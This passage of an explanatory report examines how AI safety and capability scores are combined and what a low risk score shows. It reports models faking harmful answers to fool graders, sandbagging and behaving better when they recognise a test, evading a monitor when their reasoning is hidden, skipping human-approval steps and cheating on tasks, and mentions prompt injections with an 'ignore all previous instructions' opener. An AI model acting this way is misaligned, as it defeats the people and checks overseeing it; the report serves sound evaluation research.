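The distance formula can be more lenient than the geometric mean towards very unsafe models, although it looks stricter in the previous example. A model with perfect capability and a safety score of 5 has a geometric mean of 22.4, which ranks it below a model that scores 30 on both. But the very unsafe model ranks higher by distance, because it is 95 from the ideal point and the balanced model is 99 away.

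The weights matter too. If capability has a share w of the weight, the arithmetic mean becomes

$$A_w = w\,C + (1-w)\,S$$

X wins whenever w is above about 47%, so it is only just ahead with equal weights. Capability needs at least 58% of the weight for X to win with a weighted geometric mean, and 68% with a weighted distance. Equal weighting is also a judgement. Some authors derive the weights from data instead. Ren and colleagues, for example, built a capability score from the combination of tests on which models differed most. But how much models differ on a test is a poor guide to its importance.

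Another option is to ask the people who live with the consequences. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested how well language models understand instructions from air traffic controllers. They had 40 controllers rate the severity of different mistakes, and used the ratings to weight each piece of information in an instruction. A model gets each piece right or wrong. If the wrong pieces carry a share m of the weight, the two composites are

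$$\text{weighted average} = 1 - m \qquad\qquad \text{geometric score} \approx \varepsilon^{m}$$

where ε is 0.00001, a tiny number that stops a single mistake from making the whole score exactly zero. When a model heard "flight level 250" instead of "240", it got 0.68 on the weighted average and 0.02 on the geometric score. Confusing two control stations, a much less serious mistake, cost it far less, with scores of 0.92 and 0.39.

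Controllers rated how acceptable 200 of the models' outputs were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the geometric score and 0.59 with the weighted average. In a separate exercise, they compared pairs of outputs, and the geometric score matched their preferences 76% of the time and the weighted average 64%. The advantage is modest, but it supports the idea that experts don't let several small successes make up for one dangerous error. The constant ε works like an adjustable setting for severity, although Chang and colleagues say that their formula has none. With ε at 0.01, the altitude mistake would score about 0.23 instead of 0.02. They report that their main rankings stayed the same when they varied ε.

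### How the scale can change the winner

Real results rarely come on matching scales. One test may give a percentage, another a rating in the thousands and another a number of hours. A common solution is min–max scaling, which gives the lowest result in the pool 0 and the highest 100:

$$x' = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

With only X and Y in the pool, each is best on one part and worst on the other, so their averages tie at 50. Adding a third model breaks the tie, and the winner depends on which model is added.

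| Pool | X's average | Y's average | Third model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y only | 50 | 50 | |
| With a third model at (20, 90) | 50 | 56.7 | 50 |
| With a third model at (96, 10) | 75.1 | 50 | 50 |

Adding the weak but safe model at (20, 90) widens the range of capability from 29 points to 75. On the new scale, X's lead over Y in capability shrinks to 39 points, while Y's lead in safety becomes 52. Adding the strong but unsafe model at (96, 10) instead hardly changes the range of capability but widens the range of safety to 56 points. X's lead in capability becomes 97 points and Y's lead in safety becomes 46. Whoever runs such a leaderboard could therefore change the winner by adding a model that nobody would choose, even though X and Y stay the same.

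Pal's composite applies min–max scaling to four parts and takes their geometric mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 100 because it was the best of the 12 models on every part, even though 9.4% of the wrapped requests succeeded against it. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scores 0, and Llama-3.2-1B scores about 20. Without the Qwen model, Llama-3.2-1B would have been the worst on at least three of the four parts and would have scored 0. Pal acknowledges that the results are relative to the pool of models.

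Fixed end points avoid this problem. For example, 0 can mean that every attack succeeds and 100 that none does, whichever models are in the pool.

Big differences between very safe models almost disappear on a percentage scale. If attacks succeed 1% of the time against one model and 0.1% against another, the models' safety scores are 99 and 99.9. If the two are equally capable, their arithmetic means of capability and safety differ by less than half a point, even though attacks succeed ten times as often against the first model. An author who cares about rare failures can instead compare odds, the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails.

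Pal found that how much worse small models look depends on whether the rise in attack success is measured in percentage points or odds. Wrapping the requests raised the attack success rate by 59 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 11 points for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The gap is much narrower in odds, which rose about 18-fold for the smaller model and 8-fold for the larger one. Pal argues that odds allow a fairer comparison because the rise in points depends heavily on a model's starting rate. The composite nevertheless uses the rise in points.

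### Two published composites

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) ranks models on capability and safety together. It draws on 57 safety datasets and evaluates 26 models from 14 organisations. The datasets cover openly harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to override a model's instructions, and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. Including harmless requests makes it harder for a model to score well by refusing everything.

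If x is performance and y is safety, both from 0 to 1, the overall score is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{(1-x)^2 + (1-y)^2}{2}}$$

The score is the distance to the ideal point, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible. X would get 0.574 and Y 0.66. Li and colleagues considered the arithmetic mean but rejected it because a developer gains as much by improving one part and ignoring the other as by improving both. They also rejected the root mean square, which squares the parts before averaging them. It favours lopsided models even more than the arithmetic mean does, and would give X 0.729 and Y 0.66.

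Their formula encourages balance, which isn't always the same as encouraging safety. A small model with a capability of 30 and a safety score of 75 is 70 points short on capability and only 25 short on safety, so a point of capability would raise its combined score 2.8 times as much as a point of safety. Many small models are in roughly this position. In the leaderboard's first results, average safety scores ranged only from 55 to 90, while capability varied much more. Capability therefore accounted for much of the difference between models, even though the formula treats the two parts equally.

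The safety score is also an average, which can hide a serious weakness. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest safety score, 0.90, but scored only 0.25 on a test of whether users could extract its hidden instructions.

*DeepSight* gives a starker example. Its overall score for severe risks is the unweighted average of a model's safety rates on nine tests, and it leaves out capability. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, ranked first of 14 with 74.9, and GPT-4o ranked second with 73.6. But on the manipulation test, Kimi's safety rate was 1.1%, tied for the lowest of any model, while GPT-4o's was 33.3%. That difference lowered Kimi's overall score by 3.6 points relative to GPT-4o's, but Kimi's higher safety rate on a single test of hazardous knowledge made up 2.9 of those points.

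If *DeepSight* had used the geometric mean, GPT-4o would have ranked first with a score of about 70, and Kimi eleventh with about 51. The ranking depends on whether good results on other tests can make up for near-total failure on one.

The geometric mean, however, is very sensitive to small changes near zero. All the manipulation rates are multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests that the test has 90 cases and that Kimi was safe in one of them. If it had been safe in two, its geometric mean would have risen by about 4 points, compared with 0.1 points for the arithmetic mean. A single lucky answer could therefore raise the score more than a real improvement elsewhere. With so few safe answers, it makes more sense to report that the model failed the test than to use its exact rate in a formula.

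Equal weights also have uneven effects when some tests are too easy. On two of the nine tests, the average safety rate was 95% or higher. Those tests have two ninths of the weight but do little to separate the models.

### How capability indexes work

Designing a capability index involves the same choices, although these indexes leave risk out. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its index, which combines nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category has 25% of the weight, so a point gained in one fully offsets a point lost in another. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model results, reports a total of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks. A company that wants help with office documents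 would therefore get a very different level of ability from one that wants help with chemistry.

The total score can also change while the model stays the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade some answers, and scores rose slightly. The total can also include answers from more than one model. Claude Fable 5's score included answers from the weaker model that took over blocked questions.

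The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anterola and colleagues used to measure the speed of progress, works differently. It combines 41 benchmarks, and many models have taken only some of them. A plain average would favour models that had taken the easy ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Like CAISI's score, the index gives each model a capability, C_m, and each test a difficulty, D_b. It also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with capability, α_b. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

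$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Suppose α is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 120 and 140. A score of 73% implies a capability of about 130 on the easier benchmark and about 150 on the harder one. The method can distinguish two models with the same score on different benchmarks only because other models have been tested on both, which shows how much harder one benchmark is than the other. Bayesian modelling adds a margin of uncertainty to each estimate.

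Epoch AI calls a value of 150 "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort at 150, so adding a weaker or stronger model doesn't change the size of the units.

The index is most useful for comparisons over time, because individual benchmarks become too easy after a year or two. For example, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months.

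The formula assumes that a single ability explains all the scores. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues against placing people and AI systems on one scale, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, and extends the method to four abilities. The assumption is even weaker for safety. A model that resists jailbreaks may still lie under pressure, so a single safety scale that ranks tests from easy to hard would describe it badly.

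### When one number is enough

A composite score can be used to rank many models quickly and track their progress. It can also give developers a reason to improve something they would otherwise neglect, and Li and colleagues designed their leaderboard partly for this purpose. If a ranking included only capability, a developer could weaken its model's safety training without falling in the ranking. Under their formula, X's developer would gain far more from a point of safety than from a point of capability.

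A single number also makes it harder to select flattering results. A developer who can choose among nine safety scores will probably find one to advertise. The developer can't do this if an outside group fixes the formula for a single score before anyone sees the results. The same group has to keep checking the formula, because developers will look for the easiest way to raise the total. If the formula is an arithmetic mean, the easiest way may be to improve a test on which the model already does well and leave its worst failure alone.

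A combined score can mislead when someone uses it to decide what a particular model may do. Nova Pro did better than Mistral Large at avoiding harmful work but worse at resisting hidden instructions. The average of the two results is 32.5% for Nova Pro and 47.5% for Mistral Large, where lower is safer. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails would pick Nova Pro based on this average, even though it is twice as easy to hijack.

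Averages are even less suitable when there are attackers, who will use whatever works. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, applies the same reasoning to the whole industry in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard: Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model*. An attacker who can choose among models can pick the one with the weakest safeguards, so a high average offers little protection.

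For decisions like these, a profile works better than a single score. It reports the results separately and sets a minimum standard for each serious risk. Capability thresholds already work this way. A model that reaches the threshold for biology needs extra protections even if it is very poor at hacking. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind.

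Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a similar arrangement for robots that work in places such as hospitals. Their company, Wybe Labs, hopes independent reviewers will assess each robot on eight abilities. Any overall score would be "subordinate to the profile", and nobody could base a certificate on it. Safety counts double and has a mandatory minimum. If a care-home resident asks for insulin, the robot has to recognise that it isn't allowed to give any, refuse politely and alert a nurse. A robot that can't do this reliably wouldn't get a certificate, however well it delivered meals. The proposal is an untested draft, but its rule that reviewers must publish any extra minimums before they begin an evaluation would be useful for any set of minimums.

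Floors and composites can work together. A hospital could discard every model below its minimum for medical safety or privacy, then rank the rest by capability. This is the risk budget from the safety tax argument, with a separate budget for each kind of harm. The hospital still has to set each floor, but it doesn't have to decide how many correct diagnoses would make up for one leaked patient record.

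A published summary can also include both an overall score and separate ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies instead of models, gives each company an overall grade and grades in six subjects. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. Its subject grades ranged from a B+ for sharing information to a D+ for existential safety, where no company did better. A newspaper can report the overall grade, and a regulator concerned about catastrophic risks can look up the grade for existential safety.

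A practical drawback of floors is that a tiny difference can decide whether a model passes. On one chart, Pal marks the models that attackers defeated less than 25% of the time and that gave confused replies less than 10% of the time. Phi-3.5-mini met the standard for confused replies but narrowly missed the other, with an attack success rate of 25.4%. With 400 requests, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the model's true rate could be above or below 25%. A buyer who wanted to be reasonably sure that the true rate was below 25% would need a measured rate of about 21% or lower.

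## What a low risk score shows and what safety tests should report

Suppose two language models each complete 1% of the harmful tasks in a safety test. Someone who thinks risk follows capability will want to know what the models could do if their constraints failed. Someone who thinks equally capable models differ widely in risk is more likely to take the 1% as a fact about how the models behave. Someone who thinks making a model safer makes it less capable will ask what capability the developers gave up to get the score so low. These three people disagree most about what a low score means, and they can't settle the disagreement from the score alone, because several causes can produce the same number.

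A model may get a low risk score because it can't do the harm, because it can but refuses, because it would comply but a safeguard stops it, or because it behaves better in tests than in ordinary use.

### Telling the four explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when testers change one condition and rerun the test. Here is the share of harmful tasks that each of four invented models completes.

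| Invented model | Usual test, filters on | Usual test, filters off | Usual test, helpful-only version | Disguised test, filters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Maple | 1% | 1% | 80% | 1% |
| Oak | 1% | 60% | 80% | 1% |
| Poplar | 1% | 1% | 1% | 40% |

Larch can't do the tasks, so it scores 1% under every condition. Maple can do them but refuses. Oak refuses far less often, and its filter accounts for most of its low score. Poplar can do many of the tasks but performs badly on purpose whenever it recognises a test, so its results match Larch's until the testers disguise the test as ordinary use.

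The four models need different precautions. Poplar is already dangerous. Larch's developer has to test again when it trains a stronger model. A little further training by someone else may remove Maple's refusals, and Oak is safe only while its filter is running, so publishing either model's weights would be dangerous.

Testers need a helpful-only version of a model and a serious effort at elicitation to show that the model lacks an ability, because weak elicitation also produces a low score. They can measure the effect of refusals by comparing the helpful-only version with the normal one while the filters are off, and the effect of the filters by running the same requests with the filters on and off. To detect test recognition, they have to change only the clues that suggest a test, and they can never be sure that the model no longer recognizes it as one.

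### Answers that only look harmful

These comparisons also need a grader that can recognise a harmful answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) shows that models can fool such graders. The researchers gave harmful requests to more than 80 models, which could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving an answer that wouldn't work. Many models pretended, but GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. Newer and larger Gemini models pretended more often, but Grok 3 mini did so more than the larger Grok 3. Across 41 models, the link between capability and pretending was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

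The researchers then told the models to write fake harmful answers and passed these to eight automatic graders. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled every grader. In one example, the open model QwQ-32B explained how to make two chemicals that don't exist.

Errors of this kind make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose two models each give real help with 2% of harmful requests. The first refuses all the others, while the second fakes an answer to another 30% and refuses the rest. A grader that counts every fake answer as real help will report rates of 2% for the first and 32% for the second. If the second model's developer then trains it to refuse instead of faking, its reported rate falls by 30 points, but criminals get as much help as before.

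Faking can also make a model look less capable than it is. The researchers reworded school maths problems so that they sounded dangerous and told the models to handle harmful questions by deceiving the user. Some models then gave wrong answers to problems they had solved when the wording was harmless. A tester who only marked the answers would have concluded that the models couldn't do the maths.

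The larger models' internal activity still showed signs of the deception. The researchers trained a simple detector on models' internal activity as they stated facts honestly or dishonestly. It flagged more than 99% of the fake harmful answers from three 32-billion-parameter models, and under 5% of their answers to ordinary requests. When GPT-5 read the models' written reasoning on the maths problems, it did about as well as the detector. Both methods did badly on the smallest models. In most of these tests, the researchers had told the models to deceive. Outside testers also can't see the internal activity of a closed model such as Claude.

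An automatic grader can also mistake an incompetent answer for a dangerous one. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) further trained (fine-tuned) small open models on specific tasks, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters often answered with a single letter. The grader marked many of these letters as unsafe, which probably explains much of the rise in the model's measured rate of harmful answers from 27% to 49%. The researchers recommend that testers also measure how coherent a model's answers are.

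### Fine-tuned models at a fixed level of capability

Researchers have proposed several methods to stop fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals, but their studies are hard to compare because each uses different settings, such as how long to train and which parts of the model to change. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that a study should begin with a capability goal. Researchers would first choose the settings that work best for the task, as a real user would, and then compare safety.

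Their results for SafeLoRA, a method that limits changes to the weights that matter for safety, show how much this affects the conclusion. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on school maths.

| Version | Correct on school maths | Harmful answers to unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
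| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

A study could report that SafeLoRA cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5% by showing only its safest version, which lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning. SafeLoRA's most accurate version is a fairer comparison. It gave less than half as many harmful answers as ordinary fine-tuning and scored 0.7 points lower in maths. On a set of science questions, however, SafeLoRA's most accurate version was worse on both measures. It got 69.9% of the questions right, compared with 74.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, and gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 3.6%.

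Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the training data and then less common, so a study that stopped early would exaggerate the damage. The choice of safety test also mattered, since after the maths training Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original on one set of unsafe questions but less safe on another. Setting a capability goal removes one arbitrary choice, but researchers still have to justify their safety test. The experiments covered only four small models.

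### Models that recognise a test

In one scenario Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5, a pharmacy system was about to dispense a blood thinner at ten times the normal dose, with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be, and concluded that it should raise the alarm but not intervene.

Because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, Anthropic also looked for signs of recognition in Mythos 5's internal activity and asked the model afterwards how likely it was that a conversation had been a test. Recognition rates were high by every method, and lowest in scenarios based on employees' real coding sessions. But the methods agreed only weakly with one another, so some may be unreliable or measure different things.

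Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested. It weakened three patterns of internal activity linked to this recognition and ran 200 scenarios. With one of the patterns weakened, the model talked less about being tested and misbehaved somewhat more. It more readily accepted claims of authority that it couldn't check and more often skipped steps that required human approval, but it still gave almost no help with weapons. This is only weak evidence that recognition changed the model's behaviour, because weakening some unrelated patterns changed the amount of misbehaviour about as much.

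Anthropic also checked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, read 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher reviewed the nine it flagged as most suspicious. In two of these, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 decided not to try too hard at designing DNA orders that would get past safety screening. In six, it considered refusing but then tried properly. In the ninth, it avoided a trick that would have unfairly improved its score.

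Reviews like this work best when a model writes down its intentions. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model must finish a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5 almost never managed this when the monitor could read its reasoning, but succeeded in 14.4% of attempts when the reasoning was hidden. Models may also be getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at this, and considers that weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

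In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the model's recognising that it was being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how this changed the model's behaviour. This matters because the effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test transcripts, and recognition shapes a choice in another 43%. If recognition prevented misbehaviour in all of those, the model would misbehave in 45% of transcripts without it. If recognition prevented none, the rate would still be 2%.

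Measuring the effect of recognising a test means running the same task with and without a clue that it is a test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, so some of that difference may come from Fable 5.2 recognising the test.

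### Unsafe answers that ordinary sampling misses

A test can also miss harm because the harm is rare. Some benchmarks increase the chance of this by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. Testers then see only one answer to each request.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, propose searching for unsafe behaviour instead. Their method, BOA, treats an agent's possible responses as a branching tree. It extends each branch a few words at a time, uses another model to judge how safe the branch looks, and spends more effort on the branches that look dangerous. When a branch uses a tool, BOA runs the tool and continues from the result. It drops branches that are far less likely than a typical response. If T is the set of responses that remain, the safety score is

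$$S = \frac{\sum_{r \in T,\ r\ \text{safe}} P(r)}{\sum_{r \in T} P(r)}$$

where P(r) is the probability that the agent produces response r. Suppose that an agent asked to tidy a folder has three possible responses. It asks which files matter 90% of the time, moves old files to an archive 8% of the time and deletes everything 2% of the time. Its safety score is 0.98, but greedy decoding would find only the question and rate the agent as completely safe.

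Lin and colleagues tested four older open models on 72 requests. Even on the requests that all four had handled safely under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the four, had an average safety score of only 0.88. They also tested prompt injections with and without an opening line telling the agent to ignore all its previous instructions. The attacks worked better without the line, probably because safety training teaches models to treat such phrases as suspicious. Without it, one Qwen model's score fell from 0.42 to 0.09.

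The experiments compare BOA only with greedy decoding, so they don't show how much it would add to testing a hundred random responses to each request. The formula weights each response by its probability, but the score in the experiments is described as the share of explored responses that were safe. If that share is unweighted, it will exaggerate the risk, because BOA mostly explores dangerous branches. The method is therefore better at finding unsafe behaviour than at estimating how often it happens. Testers also need the model's word probabilities, which they may not be able to get for a closed model.

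A model could try to avoid detection by misbehaving only very rarely. If it did so in one conversation in 100,000, a service with a million conversations a day would have about ten cases daily, but a test of 4,000 conversations would have a 4% chance of including one. Anthropic tested whether its models could do this by telling them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When they received a random string or clear instructions to make one, they took the action, but less than 1% of the time. Without that help, they never took it in 4,000 tries. This makes deliberately rare misbehavior an unlikely explanation for these models' low scores, but it doesn't rule out rare mistakes.

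### Publishing results before and after safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a proposal from FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish test results for each model both without its safety measures (pre-mitigation) and with them (post-mitigation). When they wrote, OpenAI had published both for its o1 model. Anthropic had published only tests of versions that rarely refused, Google only tests with safety measures in place, and DeepSeek no safety evaluation of R1.

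They illustrated the idea with four models. They had no access to versions without safety measures, so they estimated dangerous capability from the models' answers to harmless questions about hazardous chemistry. They then rewrote the questions as requests someone building a chemical weapon might make and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
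|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Bowen and colleagues set thresholds of 60% for chemistry and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o is above both, which they call a serious safety concern. They consider o1 suitable for release through OpenAI's own servers, provided that nobody steals the weights or trains away its refusals. The other two models, Claude and Gemini, might be safe even with wider access. A tester who looked only at compliance would have grouped o1 with them.

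They say the lines are arbitrary, and moving the chemistry line from 60% to 50% would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same group as o1. The requests were also fairly simple, so the compliance rates don't show how well the models would resist a determined attacker. Bowen and colleagues want developers to report that as well.

Among the invented models, publishing both results would distinguish Larch from Maple and Oak, but not Maple from Oak, because a single result after mitigation combines the effects of refusals and filters. It also wouldn't expose Poplar. Some developers now publish more detail than Bowen and colleagues found in 2025. For example, Anthropic reports in its system card for the 5.1 models that outside testers worked on versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

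### The European rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Code of Practice lets developers skip some testing when a new model resembles one that they have already assessed. This "safe reference model" must have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed the full assessment for the risk in question, and the developer must know enough about how it works.

The new model must meet three conditions. First, the developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for it to cause greater harm. Second, it must do no more than negligibly better than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Third, there must be no known differences between the two models, such as in design, capabilities, propensities or safety measures, that could be expected to increase the risk. If the new model meets these conditions, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent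 outside evaluation for that risk.

The benchmark condition uses capability to estimate risk, which is sound up to a point. If a new model is no more capable than the old one, it can't add much to the most harm someone could do with the old one. But if the old model's risk was acceptable because of its refusals or filters, a new model with the same skills and weaker refusals would be more dangerous and could still pass the benchmarks.

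The condition about known differences is meant to catch this, so the rule doesn't rely on capability alone. But a developer who hasn't tested the new model's propensities may not know that they have changed, and skill benchmarks reveal little about them. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless yes-or-no questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers from 5.1% to 7.8%, and a developer could easily have assumed that such training was safe. A model could also score low on a benchmark because it was deliberately performing below its ability. The rule would be safer if developers also had to test the new model's refusals and resistance to attack, using the same tests they ran on the reference model.

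### Testing the whole system

Users and attackers interact with a model and everything the developer has connected to it, including filters, fallback models, search tools, stored memories and human reviewers. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes evaluating this whole system. A system might answer one request with a small model, look up documents for another and send a third to a person, so its safety depends partly on whether it sends each request to the right place.

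They score a system by subtracting its costs from the value of the work it does:

$$\text{RADE} = U - \lambda\Big(C_{\text{model}} + C_{\text{retries}} + C_{\text{review}} + \sum_k p_k L_k\Big)$$

U is the average value of correct work per request, and the C terms are the costs of running the models, retrying and having people check answers. For each kind of failure k, p is how often it happens and L is the damage it does. The factor λ converts costs into the same units as value. Suppose a customer-service system delivers 90 cents of value per request, costs 10 cents to run and makes a $20 mistake in 1% of requests. Its score is 90 − 10 − 20 = 60 cents. An extra check that costs 5 cents and catches half the mistakes would raise the score to 65 cents.

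Each severe harm, such as dangerous medical advice, has a maximum probability instead of being counted in this sum. A system that exceeds any of these limits doesn't qualify, however useful it is.

An attacker gets whatever the whole system provides. For a model with fallbacks, such as Claude Fable, the "practical" tests described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which include refusals and fallback answers, are therefore the right ones for measuring the risk to the public. Abbas and colleagues also suggest running the same requests through each new version and measuring how often the outcome changes:

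$$D = \Pr\big[g_{\text{old}}(x) \ne g_{\text{new}}(x)\big]$$

Here g is what the system does with request x, such as answering it, blocking it or passing it to a person. Testers could find which requests Fable 5.2 no longer blocks by running the same harmful and harmless requests through both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, then checking each request whose outcome changed.

*RADE* is a proposal and reports no experiments. Someone has to decide how heavily to weigh each failure and where to set the limits for severe harms, and the company running the system benefits from lenient choices. Abbas and colleagues therefore want companies to publish and justify these choices, and they want the limits to hold for every affected group, not just on average. A whole-system test also can't show what would happen if someone stole the weights and ran the model alone, so tests of a helpful-only version are still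 needed.

### What a safety report should state

Readers can't interpret a risk score without knowing how the testers got it. Even which version of the model was tested can be unclear. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that outside testers at METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A report should give at least the following details for every result.

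| What to state | Details to include | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Date or stage of training, whether it was a helpful-only version, and how it differs from the released model | Readers apply a result to a model that nobody tested |
| Safeguards active | Refusal training, filters, system instructions and limits on access | A model that a filter holds back looks like one that refuses or lacks the skill |
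| Treatment of blocked answers | How many there were, and whether the tester counted them as failures, used the fallback model's answers or left them out | The same model can score 93% or 56%, as Fable 5 did on GPQA |
| Effort spent on attack | Hours, attempts, tools, the testers' skill, and whether they could adapt after failing | A model that nobody seriously attacked looks secure |
| Uncertainty | Numbers of tasks and runs, margins of error, the grader's error rate, the effect of test recognition, and known gaps | Chance, grading errors or good behaviour under test look like safety |

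Known gaps are the easiest part of a safety test report to leave out. Anthropic lists several for its automated audit of Mythos 5.1, which was mostly in English and had limited coverage of very long tasks and of models working together.

Developers have reasons to withhold some of this. A detailed account of a successful attack could help others repeat it, and evidence about how a model speeds up research could help competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's material. Published test questions can also end up in training data, where later models may learn the answers or how to recognise the test. These reasons justify withholding the wording of an attack or the questions in a test, but they hardly justify withholding how many hours testers spent or how they scored blocked answers. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers at least disclose whether a model has crossed a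 threshold for dangerous capability. They also want government institutes to have secure access to versions without safety measures, so that someone outside the company can check the results the public can't see.
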